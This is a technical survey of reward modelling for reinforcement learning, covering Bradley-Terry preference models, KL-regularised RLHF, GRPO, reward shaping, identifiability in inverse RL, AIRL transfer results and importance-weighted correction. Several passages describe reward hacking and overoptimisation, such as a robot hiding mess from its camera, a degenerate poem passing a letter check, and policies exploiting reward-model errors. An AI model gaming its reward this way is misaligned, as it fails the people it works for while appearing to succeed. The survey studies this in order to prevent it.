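# Reward modelling with transfer and weakly supervised learning for robust reinforcement learning

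## Reward models and why the reward is the bottleneck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent is a program that might control a robot, play a game or write text. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward later. The reward is its only information about what its designers want, so training on a flawed reward produces an agent with corresponding flaws, and further training often makes them worse.

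Reward modelling means learning the reward from data, usually human judgements, when nobody can write it down exactly. Good judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and cheap ones contain errors. Transfer learning eases the shortage by reusing a reward, a model or judgements from one setting in another. Weakly supervised learning learns a usable reward from labels that are noisy, missing, coarse or given by an unreliable judge.

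### States, actions, policies and returns

Formally, reinforcement learning is a loop. At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state and is now usually a neural network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, say 65°F, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

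Heating a cold room earns nothing at first, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to start. What it maximises instead is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the room takes two steps to reach the target range and then stays there for three, giving rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return is 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or 2.2.

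Language models fit the same scheme in a simpler form. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one response, so discounting is usually unnecessary.

A reward function is any rule that assigns a reward to a state and an action. The true reward is the reward function that expresses what the designers want, and usually nobody observes it directly. A reward model is a learned function $r_\theta$ that predicts the true reward and is used in its place during training ($\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable numbers).

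### Why people cannot simply write the reward

The thermostat's reward fits on one line because the owner cares about temperature and a sensor measures it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that has to clean a table. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, but no sensor measures cleanliness. A designer could reward the robot for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the table, but then the robot could get full reward by sweeping the crockery onto the floor or turning the camera to the wall. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a policy collects reward while failing at the task. The designer can add penalties for breaking plates and moving the camera, but each penalty needs its own detector and its own weight relative to the others.

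Hand-designed rewards work for some tasks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the walker, a standard simulated robot. Its designers had to find reward terms that together produce walking, and they used the sum of terms for staying upright, moving forward and not wasting effort.

Lambert illustrates the difficulty for language models with a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but no code can check whether the poem is good. The text "Goldfish. Goldfish. Goldfish." passes the letter check.

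Most people can tell which of two poems is better, or which of two video clips shows the cleaner table, and reward modelling uses these comparisons. Yu and colleagues also review two alternatives. Rewards can be inferred from expert demonstrations, but many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Rewards can also be given for achieving a stated goal, but then the agent gets no signal until it reaches the goal. Comparisons have the advantage that the judge needs neither the skill to do the task nor a precise description of success.

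### From comparisons to a score

The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 between two scores gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps, so a reward model's score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

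Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, take a real comparison from a dataset called PRISM. A user asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the latter. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. It then predicts the annotator's choice with probability 0.73. Training minimises the loss

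$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

which here is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. Had the annotator chosen Zuma, the gap would have been −1 and the loss 1.31. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice: 0.27 for the label it expected, 0.73 for the label it did not. Surprising labels therefore pull hardest on the reward model, which is a good thing when the label is right and a problem when the annotator misclicked.

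The label is also a single bit, so it does not record whether the annotator preferred the longer answer for its accuracy, its caution or its length. The reward model has to infer the reason from many comparisons, and it may learn to reward length.

As Lambert describes, engineers build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Even an ordinary reward model therefore starts from a form of transfer learning, because a few thousand comparisons are too few for a network to learn language from scratch.

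### From a score to a policy

Once there is a reward, most current systems use a policy gradient method. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a small update to the policy's parameters follows:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the output $a$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the output scored than an average output for the same state. The update makes the output more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative, regardless of why the output received its score.

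For that reason a second term usually holds the policy near its starting point. The KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\theta] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

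with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy weights the reference probability of each response $y$ to the prompt $x$ by an exponential of the reward. A small $\beta$ makes the exponential steep.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They next collect human comparisons of the model's outputs and fit a reward model to them, then train the policy against the reward model with the KL penalty. Christiano and colleagues applied the core of this procedure to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.

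Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks an output and returns a reward, usually 1 or 0. The Manning edition of Lambert's book gives answer matching in mathematics and unit tests in programming as typical verifiers. The letter check on the goldfish poem is another. Lambert treats RLHF and RLVR as separate stages of training for the same model, with RLHF used for style and hard-to-state preferences and RLVR for tasks with checkable answers. Many RLVR systems turn off the KL penalty, presumably because their builders trust a verifier more than a learned score. Verifiers still make mistakes. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that a verifier rewards, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it fails to reward. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's index J,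 which measures how informative the reward is.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, is a popular algorithm for RLVR. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a second large network to estimate the average score. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

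Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes four goldfish poems and only one passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the passing poem has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the verifier passes the good poem but also wrongly passes a bad one, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and that one error changes all four advantages. The bad poem's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1, the good poem's falls from 1.73 to 1, and the other two fall from −0.58 to −1.

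### What labels cost

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots learned from 700 human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, or 35 to 58 minutes in total. Such training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch and score step by step. The reward model made the approach practical by generalising from the few clips people saw to the many they did not.

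Preference labels for language are more expensive because the judgements are harder. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and takes about six weeks to deliver, and expects teams to discard a good part of the early batches. The labels also become somewhat less useful with each new model, because comparisons work best on outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) names cost as a main reason developers now ask language models to make the comparisons instead. This lowers the price per label but introduces the judging model's errors.

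### Three meanings of robustness

Calling a reward model robust can mean different things. One is robustness to shift, which means that the reward stays accurate when the inputs or the environment change. For example, if the table-cleaning robot moves to a kitchen with a dark table and worse light, a reward model trained on clips of the old kitchen has to score scenes that were not in its training data. When only the inputs change and the correct label for each input stays the same, this is called covariate shift. Reward models handle such shifts poorly, and Zhong and colleagues attribute much of their unreliability in training to poor generalisation outside their own data.

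A reward model is robust to label error if it learns nearly the right reward even when some labels are wrong. Christiano and colleagues built in some of this robustness by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. The assumption barely changes the prediction for a reward gap of 1, where the probability of a preference falls from 0.73 to 0.71, but it matters for obvious pairs. If the gap between two clips is 6 and the annotator presses the wrong button, the assumption reduces the loss from 6.0 to about 3.0, so the mistake distorts the learned reward less.

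The remaining meaning, robustness to optimisation, has no counterpart in ordinary prediction. The policy changes the reward model's inputs as it moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places reward hacking where the policy drifts out of the region in which the reward model is reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the alignment analogue of covariate shift, except that the new distribution moves further as optimisation gets stronger.

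The exact solution above shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the reference model produces a flawed response, such as the poem that only repeats "Goldfish", once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 1 point above all other responses, which it scores equally. With $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy produces the flawed response 1.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 69% of the time. Yet a test set of 1,000 comparisons drawn from the reference model would probably not contain any examples of it, so the flaw would not lower the reward model's measured accuracy in either case. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally. Because the policy depends on an exponential of the learned reward, the errors that matter are those where that reward is high.

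An error is exploitable if the policy can learn to trigger it. Random misclicks are mostly not exploitable, because no output reliably causes them. A reward model can therefore cope well with noisy labels and still fail under optimisation. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising in training while the true reward stalls or falls.

### Transfer learning and weak supervision

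Masashi Sugiyama, who leads a machine learning team at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, presented weak supervision, distribution shift and reward modelling together at the Statistical Safeguarding Workshop in April 2026. In a July 2026 talk, Sugiyama presented transfer learning and weak supervision as sharing the aim of robust and flexible reward modelling.

Transfer learning means using data or models from one distribution, task or environment to learn in another. For rewards, this can mean reusing a reward function unchanged in a new environment, fine-tuning a reward model from one task on a few labels from the next, or reweighting old comparisons to approximate the outputs of a newer policy. Reweighting uses importance weights, which are the probability of an example under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. These methods all rely on something staying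 the same between the two settings. If the new household also wants its table free of crumbs and plates, the labels from the old kitchen still hold and only the images differ. But if it wants the candlesticks left where they are, the true reward has changed, and reweighting old labels will not reveal the change.

Weak supervision means training on labels that are noisy, incomplete, coarse or from an unreliable source. Usage varies. Sugiyama (2024), in *Towards More Robust and Reliable Machine Learning*, keeps "weak supervision" for insufficient information and lists label noise as a separate problem, while the wider sense covers both. Four kinds of weak label matter for rewards:

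| Kind of label | What is wrong | Table-cleaning robot | Goldfish poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Some labels are false | A tired annotator picks the clip with the dirtier table | The letter check trips over a quotation mark and fails a correct poem |
| Missing | Most examples have no label | People judge 700 pairs of clips and never see the rest | Readers compare a few hundred poems out of many thousands |
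| Coarse | One label covers many decisions | "Clean" or "not clean" after a ten-minute run | One mark for the poem, none for its lines |
| From a weaker judge | The judge knows less than the learner | A small vision model grades the clips | A small language model grades a larger one |

Annotators can disagree because they want different things as well as because they make mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability number and multiply the reward gap between two answers by it. For a gap of 1, an annotator with reliability 3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, while one with reliability 0.5 does so only 62% of the time. These models assume that annotators share the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they apply them, which is not true of two readers who want different things from a poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises examining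 such disagreement, since a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority.

When some labels are missing, a model can supply them. These pseudo-labels take almost no effort to produce, but a model trained on its own predictions can become more confident in its mistakes. When labels are coarse, it is hard to tell which part of an episode was responsible for the label. Zhong and colleagues give the example of mathematical solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Rewarding the final answer reinforces the faulty steps along with the good ones, but labels for every step are expensive to collect.

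A judge weaker than the system it evaluates combines several of these difficulties. Its mistakes follow patterns, so they do not average out as misclicks do, and a capable policy can learn the patterns. People are the weaker judge wherever a system outperforms them, and Zhong and colleagues give this as another reason for the interest in AI feedback.

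## When a reward learned in one environment is valid in another

A learned reward can fail in a new environment even when every label used to train it was correct. Suppose the table-cleaning robot gets a new arm, or moves to a house where the plates slide more easily. Its owner still wants a clean table, so the true reward is the same, but the dynamics (the probabilities of each next state after each action) have changed. Covariate shift under fixed dynamics is a separate problem. Many rewards fit the original data equally well, and some of them rank actions wrongly under the new dynamics.

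### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make an expert's demonstrations optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward always does this, because all behaviour is optimal when every action in every state earns the same amount. More demonstrations therefore can't rule it out. Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data leave several candidates.

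To get more out of demonstrations, theorists often assume an expert who is slightly random, taking every action sometimes and better actions more often. The technical term is entropy-regularised. The expert's frequencies then show how much better one action is than another, which rules out the constant reward unless the expert acts completely at random. A great deal still stays open. Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with such an expert's policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

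$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ measures how random the expert is, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $v$ assigns a number to each state. Any choice of $v$ gives a valid reward. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions there are 64 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies three independent numbers per state, or 48 in all, and 16 remain free.

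An expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or because it leads to a good state, and the choice looks the same in both cases.

Comparisons can determine a reward more precisely than demonstrations can. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data would leave undetermined even if it were unlimited. If annotators compare clips of any length, and their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur in that environment. If they compare only whole episodes, the reward can again vary in most of the ways that come from assigning a number to each state. Perfect annotators would provide less information than these fallible ones, because their answers show only the order of two clips, while the share of mistakes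 on a pair also shows how much the clips differ in reward.

### Potential-based shaping

The free number for each state has a longer history in reward design. Designers often add rewards to guide an agent that learns slowly. This practice, called shaping, can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 points at a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point in total, so with no discounting the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Shaping backfired in this way in a more complicated bicycle simulation in 1998, where the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

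Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the additions that are safe. Give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any number, and add to each step the discounted change in potential:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road still add 3 points for each step forward, but they also subtract 3 for each step back. These cancel when the rider goes back and forth, so doing so loses 2 points, as it did originally.

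When the additions are summed along a path, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, the second adds $\gamma(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1))$, and the two $\Phi(s_1)$ terms sum to zero. If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. Every path from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best path does not change.

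The proof in Klassen's slides covers random transitions as well. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

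$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is $Q - \Phi$. Shaping lowers the value of all actions in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so their order doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number may alter the optimal policy. Shaping is useful to a designer who wants to speed up training. It is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because an optimal expert behaves identically under the true reward and every shaped version of it. The $v$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues is a shaping potential with its sign reversed.

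### What happens when two transitions swap

This ambiguity can cause an error when the environment's transitions change. Suppose that from state X, action a leads to state G, where the agent receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends, while action b leads to state B, where it receives 0. With a discount of 0.9, a is worth 9 from X and b is worth 0. Inverse reinforcement learning might return a reward of 9 for taking a in X and 0 for everything else, which ranks the two actions correctly. But if the transitions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to G, the learned reward still favors a even though b is now the better action.

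| Environment | Action | Leads to | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a | G | 9 | 9 |
| Original | b | B | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | a | B | 9 | 0 |
| Swapped | b | G | 0 | 9 |

A policy trained on the learned reward still picks a, which now earns nothing, while b would earn a discounted 9.

The learned reward is the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 at G and 0 everywhere else. The shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the step from X to G and subtracts 10 at G, which cancels the reward there. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why this reward fails when the dynamics change. Potential-based shaping is safe in every environment when the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, but the learned reward assigns the 9 to the action, which builds the old dynamics into it. A reward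 that gave 9 for any step from X to G would still have been valid after the swap. The training data can't supply one, because b never led to G in the original environment.

Random outcomes make it harder to transfer a learned reward. Suppose a wiping motion clears the table 80% of the time and breaks a glass 20% of the time, with true rewards of 10 and 0, for an average of 8. A learned reward of 5 for a clear table and 20 for a broken glass also averages 8, so it produces the same behaviour in that kitchen. In a kitchen where the two outcomes are equally likely, the true average falls to 5 and the learned average rises to 12.5.

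Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any data that depend on the reward only through the values of actions, including all demonstrations by the usual kinds of expert. If the reward may depend on the next state, then for every action whose dynamics have changed, the data are compatible with any average reward in the new environment. A robot trained in simulation faces this problem in principle even if the simulator is only slightly wrong. A particular learning algorithm may still arrive at a sensible reward, but the data alone don't guarantee it.

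### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to let the reward depend only on the current state. In the example, such a reward can't attach the 9 to action a. It has to make G worth more than B, so it also gives the right answer after the swap.

Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward that depends only on the state equals the true reward, up to an added constant, under two conditions. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the dynamics must link every state to every other. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The links matter because a shaping term normally varies with the next state, which a state-only reward cannot do. A state-only reward can therefore include a shaping term only if the potential is equal for all states reachable in one step from the same state. If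 all states are linked, such a potential is constant. The added constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if the agent can end an episode early, it could make stopping look better or worse than it is.

Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy trains on a reward computed from the discriminator's output, which makes its steps harder to tell apart. If nothing restricts the discriminator, it ends up learning the advantage of each action in the training environment. In the example, leaving the expert's randomness aside, the advantage is 0 for a and −9 for b, so a policy trained on it fails after the swap just as before. AIRL therefore splits the discriminator's score into two parts:

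$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $h$ captures the shaping, and $g$ represents the reward. After training, the engineer keeps $g$ and trains a new policy on it in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues tested this on two changes. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. A wall forced it round the left side during the demonstrations and round the right side in the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the test version had two front legs shrunk and disabled. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

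| What the test policy relied on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert, no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The reward that could depend on actions did no better than copying the expert, since both sent the point along a path that the wall now blocked. With the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which it did with no other learned reward, but it scored far below an ant trained on the true reward. Both ants used the same training algorithm, so most of the gap probably comes from the reward.

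An older method in the same experiment still transferred poorly when its reward was restricted to states, scoring −41.8 in the maze and −43.4 with the ant. Fu and colleagues note that it struggled even on the original tasks, and a reward has to be learned well there before it can transfer.

The premise about the true reward is restrictive. The walker's reward in the previous section included a term for not wasting effort, which depends on the action, so no function of position alone can express it. The restriction can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. Fu and colleagues tested both versions of AIRL on imitating a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. The state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840, close to the expert's 1,811. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, try to relax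 the premise by learning the reward from a compressed representation of each state and action that carries as little information about the dynamics as possible. On four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards matched the true reward more closely than those of earlier adversarial methods and led to higher returns.

### Demonstrations from several environments

A demonstration in the swapped environment would have ruled out the reward that gives 9 to action a, because the expert there chooses b. Cao and colleagues formalise this idea by proving that if two entropy-regularised experts share a reward and act in sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The reward may depend on actions, so the theorem does not need the state-only premise.

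A second environment usually provides more than enough equations to determine the reward. With 16 states and 4 actions, each environment leaves 16 unknowns, or 32 in total. The two experts must agree on the reward of all 64 state-action pairs, which gives 64 equations. These fail to determine the reward when they repeat each other, a case that *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward, observing the two experts cannot distinguish that reward from the true one. The two environments can also share their dynamics and differ only in how heavily the experts discount the future, provided this difference is enough to prevent such a match.

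The theorem's "sufficiently different" condition is either met or not, but in practice the size of the difference also matters. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. For example, two kitchens that differ only by a slightly stickier table would satisfy the theorem but be of little use for recovering the reward from a few hours of demonstrations.

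Rolland and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the same setting. Once the behaviour of several experts has determined the reward, an engineer can train an optimal policy in any other environment that shares it. For variety, Rolland and colleagues suggest simulated robots with different friction or mass, or one expert who adapts as a single environment changes over time. The method requires experts to be near-optimal in every environment, with the same kind of randomness in each, and the paper acknowledges that real people do not behave this way. Someone who has just moved house may put plates in odd places because the kitchen is unfamiliar, and the algorithm would infer a preference from that.

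### Choosing the environments

If several environments are needed, it matters which ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) shows why more feedback from the same environment may not help. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = w \cdot \phi$. If one feature counts spills on carpet and the training kitchen has no carpet, that feature is zero in every clip. It never affects a comparison, a correction or a demonstration, so the feedback can't determine its weight. An error in that weight would show up only in a kitchen with carpet.

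Their theorem generalises this. Each piece of feedback is a judgement that one path's features, weighted by $w$, score at least as high as another's. Suppose two paths in a second environment differ in their features in a way that no combination of differences between paths in the first can produce. Then the weights can change enough to reverse a judgement in the second environment without affecting any in the first, so even unlimited, error-free feedback from the first environment leaves the reward ambiguous.

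Larian and colleagues propose a teaching method called HSCOT. It lists every distinct constraint that feedback in any training environment could reveal, then repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints until none are left. It selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. They tested it on 50 small gridworlds and 50 lava mazes, holding back a fifth of each for evaluation. They measured regret, the true return that a policy loses by training on the learned reward. Over 10 repetitions, HSCOT had zero regret on the unseen gridworlds and almost none on the unseen lava mazes. The same amount of feedback drawn uniformly from the training environments left clear regret in both.

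With demonstrations in the gridworlds, uniform sampling learned less than HSCOT even though it used more environments on average (5.2 versus 4.3), so the number of environments does not explain the difference.

The kind of feedback mattered too, and the best kind depended on how much was available. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the candidates most, because one demonstration shows that the chosen action beats all its alternatives at each state along the way. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them further than demonstrations do, because they can also rank two bad paths. In the lava mazes, emergency stops provided more information than comparisons of random pairs of paths. People stop an agent just before it enters the lava, which carries the largest penalty, whereas two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch it.

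These results come from a favourable setting. The teacher knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment and never makes a mistake. Transitions are deterministic, and the unseen mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous environments to future work.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments without knowing the reward. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each candidate reward. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret across the candidates, then selects the environment where this lowest regret is highest. An expert gives demonstrations in that environment, the algorithm updates the probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

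Suppose candidates R1 and R2 have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the discount is 0.9. In one maze, a single policy is optimal under both, so the expected regret is zero and a demonstration would provide no useful information. In another, the policy that is best on average collects R2's reward but misses R1's, which is 12 steps away. Its expected regret is 0.3 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.085, so the algorithm picks this maze.

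They then tested the learned rewards under new dynamics, in a maze and on three simulated robots. Higher scores are better:

| Source of the reward or policy | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

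Choosing environments deliberately rather than at random helped in the maze and on Swimmer. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did about as well, with differences within the reported error. Most of the benefit there came from variety, which is easier to arrange. On Swimmer, direct imitation beat every learned reward, presumably because the expert's movements still worked under the new dynamics. Both methods that use several environments also need someone to build or alter them and an expert to perform in each, which is easy in a simulator but expensive in real kitchens.

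### Acting well under every remaining candidate

Sometimes no further data are available. According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods then take an arbitrary reward that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose keeping the whole feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, meaning all the rewards that fit, and choosing the policy whose worst loss over that set is smallest:

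$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left[ J^*(r) - J^{\pi}(r) \right]$$

Here $J^{\pi}(r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the new environment if $r$ is the true reward, and $J^*(r)$ is the best return possible there.

Suppose the demonstrations in the earlier example left only two candidate rewards, one giving 10 for reaching G and one giving 9 for taking a in X. In the original environment, a is the best action under both. In the swapped environment, always taking a loses 9 if the first candidate is true, and always taking b loses 9 if the second is. Taking each action half the time loses 4.5 in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

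The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, so it may not hold if the assumption about how the expert behaves is wrong. The calculation can also be hard. Lazzati and Metelli list planning under new dynamics as one application of their framework, but their efficient algorithm covers a narrower task, estimating how strongly someone would prefer one policy to another. Where the calculation is feasible, it gives the worst-case loss, here 4.5 out of 9, but doesn't show which candidate reward is correct. A designer can weigh that loss against the cost of one more demonstration. Seeing the expert take b in the swapped environment would eliminate the second candidate and reduce the worst-case loss to zero.

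## Correcting a reward model as the policy moves away from its data

Even in a fixed environment, training a policy changes the inputs its reward model must score. In RLHF, annotators usually compare responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning began, and later responses can look quite different. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) cites a chatbot whose average response more than doubled in length during this training.

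If annotators would still judge any given pair of responses the same way, the policy's move away from the reward model's training data is covariate shift, and importance weighting can correct for it without new labels.

### Why the best fit depends on the policy

Suppose a reward model for the goldfish poem has one parameter, the number of points it gives per line. Readers prefer longer poems up to eight lines and shorter ones after that. They have labelled 100 pairs of poems that differ in length by one line. The initial policy mostly writes short poems, so in 90 of the pairs neither poem is longer than eight lines, and readers chose the longer one. In the other 10, both poems have at least eight lines, and readers chose the shorter one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives the longer poem a 90% chance of winning, which corresponds to about 2.2 points per line.

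A policy trained on this reward writes longer poems, and soon 80% of its pairs are long. The reward model still adds 2.2 points for every extra line, though readers now usually prefer fewer lines. A million more labels on the initial policy's poems would not change this, because the proportion of long pairs in the data would stay the same.

Importance weighting reweights the old pairs to match the new proportions. Each long pair gets a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each short pair gets 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. The long pairs then make up 80% of the total weight, and the best fit becomes −1.4 points per line, which is right for most of the poems the policy now writes.

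Weighting helps here because the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward. A model that could represent "longer up to eight lines, then shorter" could learn this from the original pairs, and weights would mostly add noise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) interprets overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. It assumes that human preferences are generally too complicated for the reward model to match exactly. Ordinary RLHF may then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

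### The importance-weighted loss

Let $\pi_1$ be the initial policy, $\pi_i$ the current one, and $\ell(z)$ the reward model's loss on a labelled comparison $z$. The loss that matters is the average over comparisons from the current policy, but the labels come from the initial one. Multiplying and dividing by the old probability connects the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\ell] = \sum_z P_i(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z P_1(z)\,\frac{P_i(z)}{P_1(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{P_1}[w\,\ell]$$

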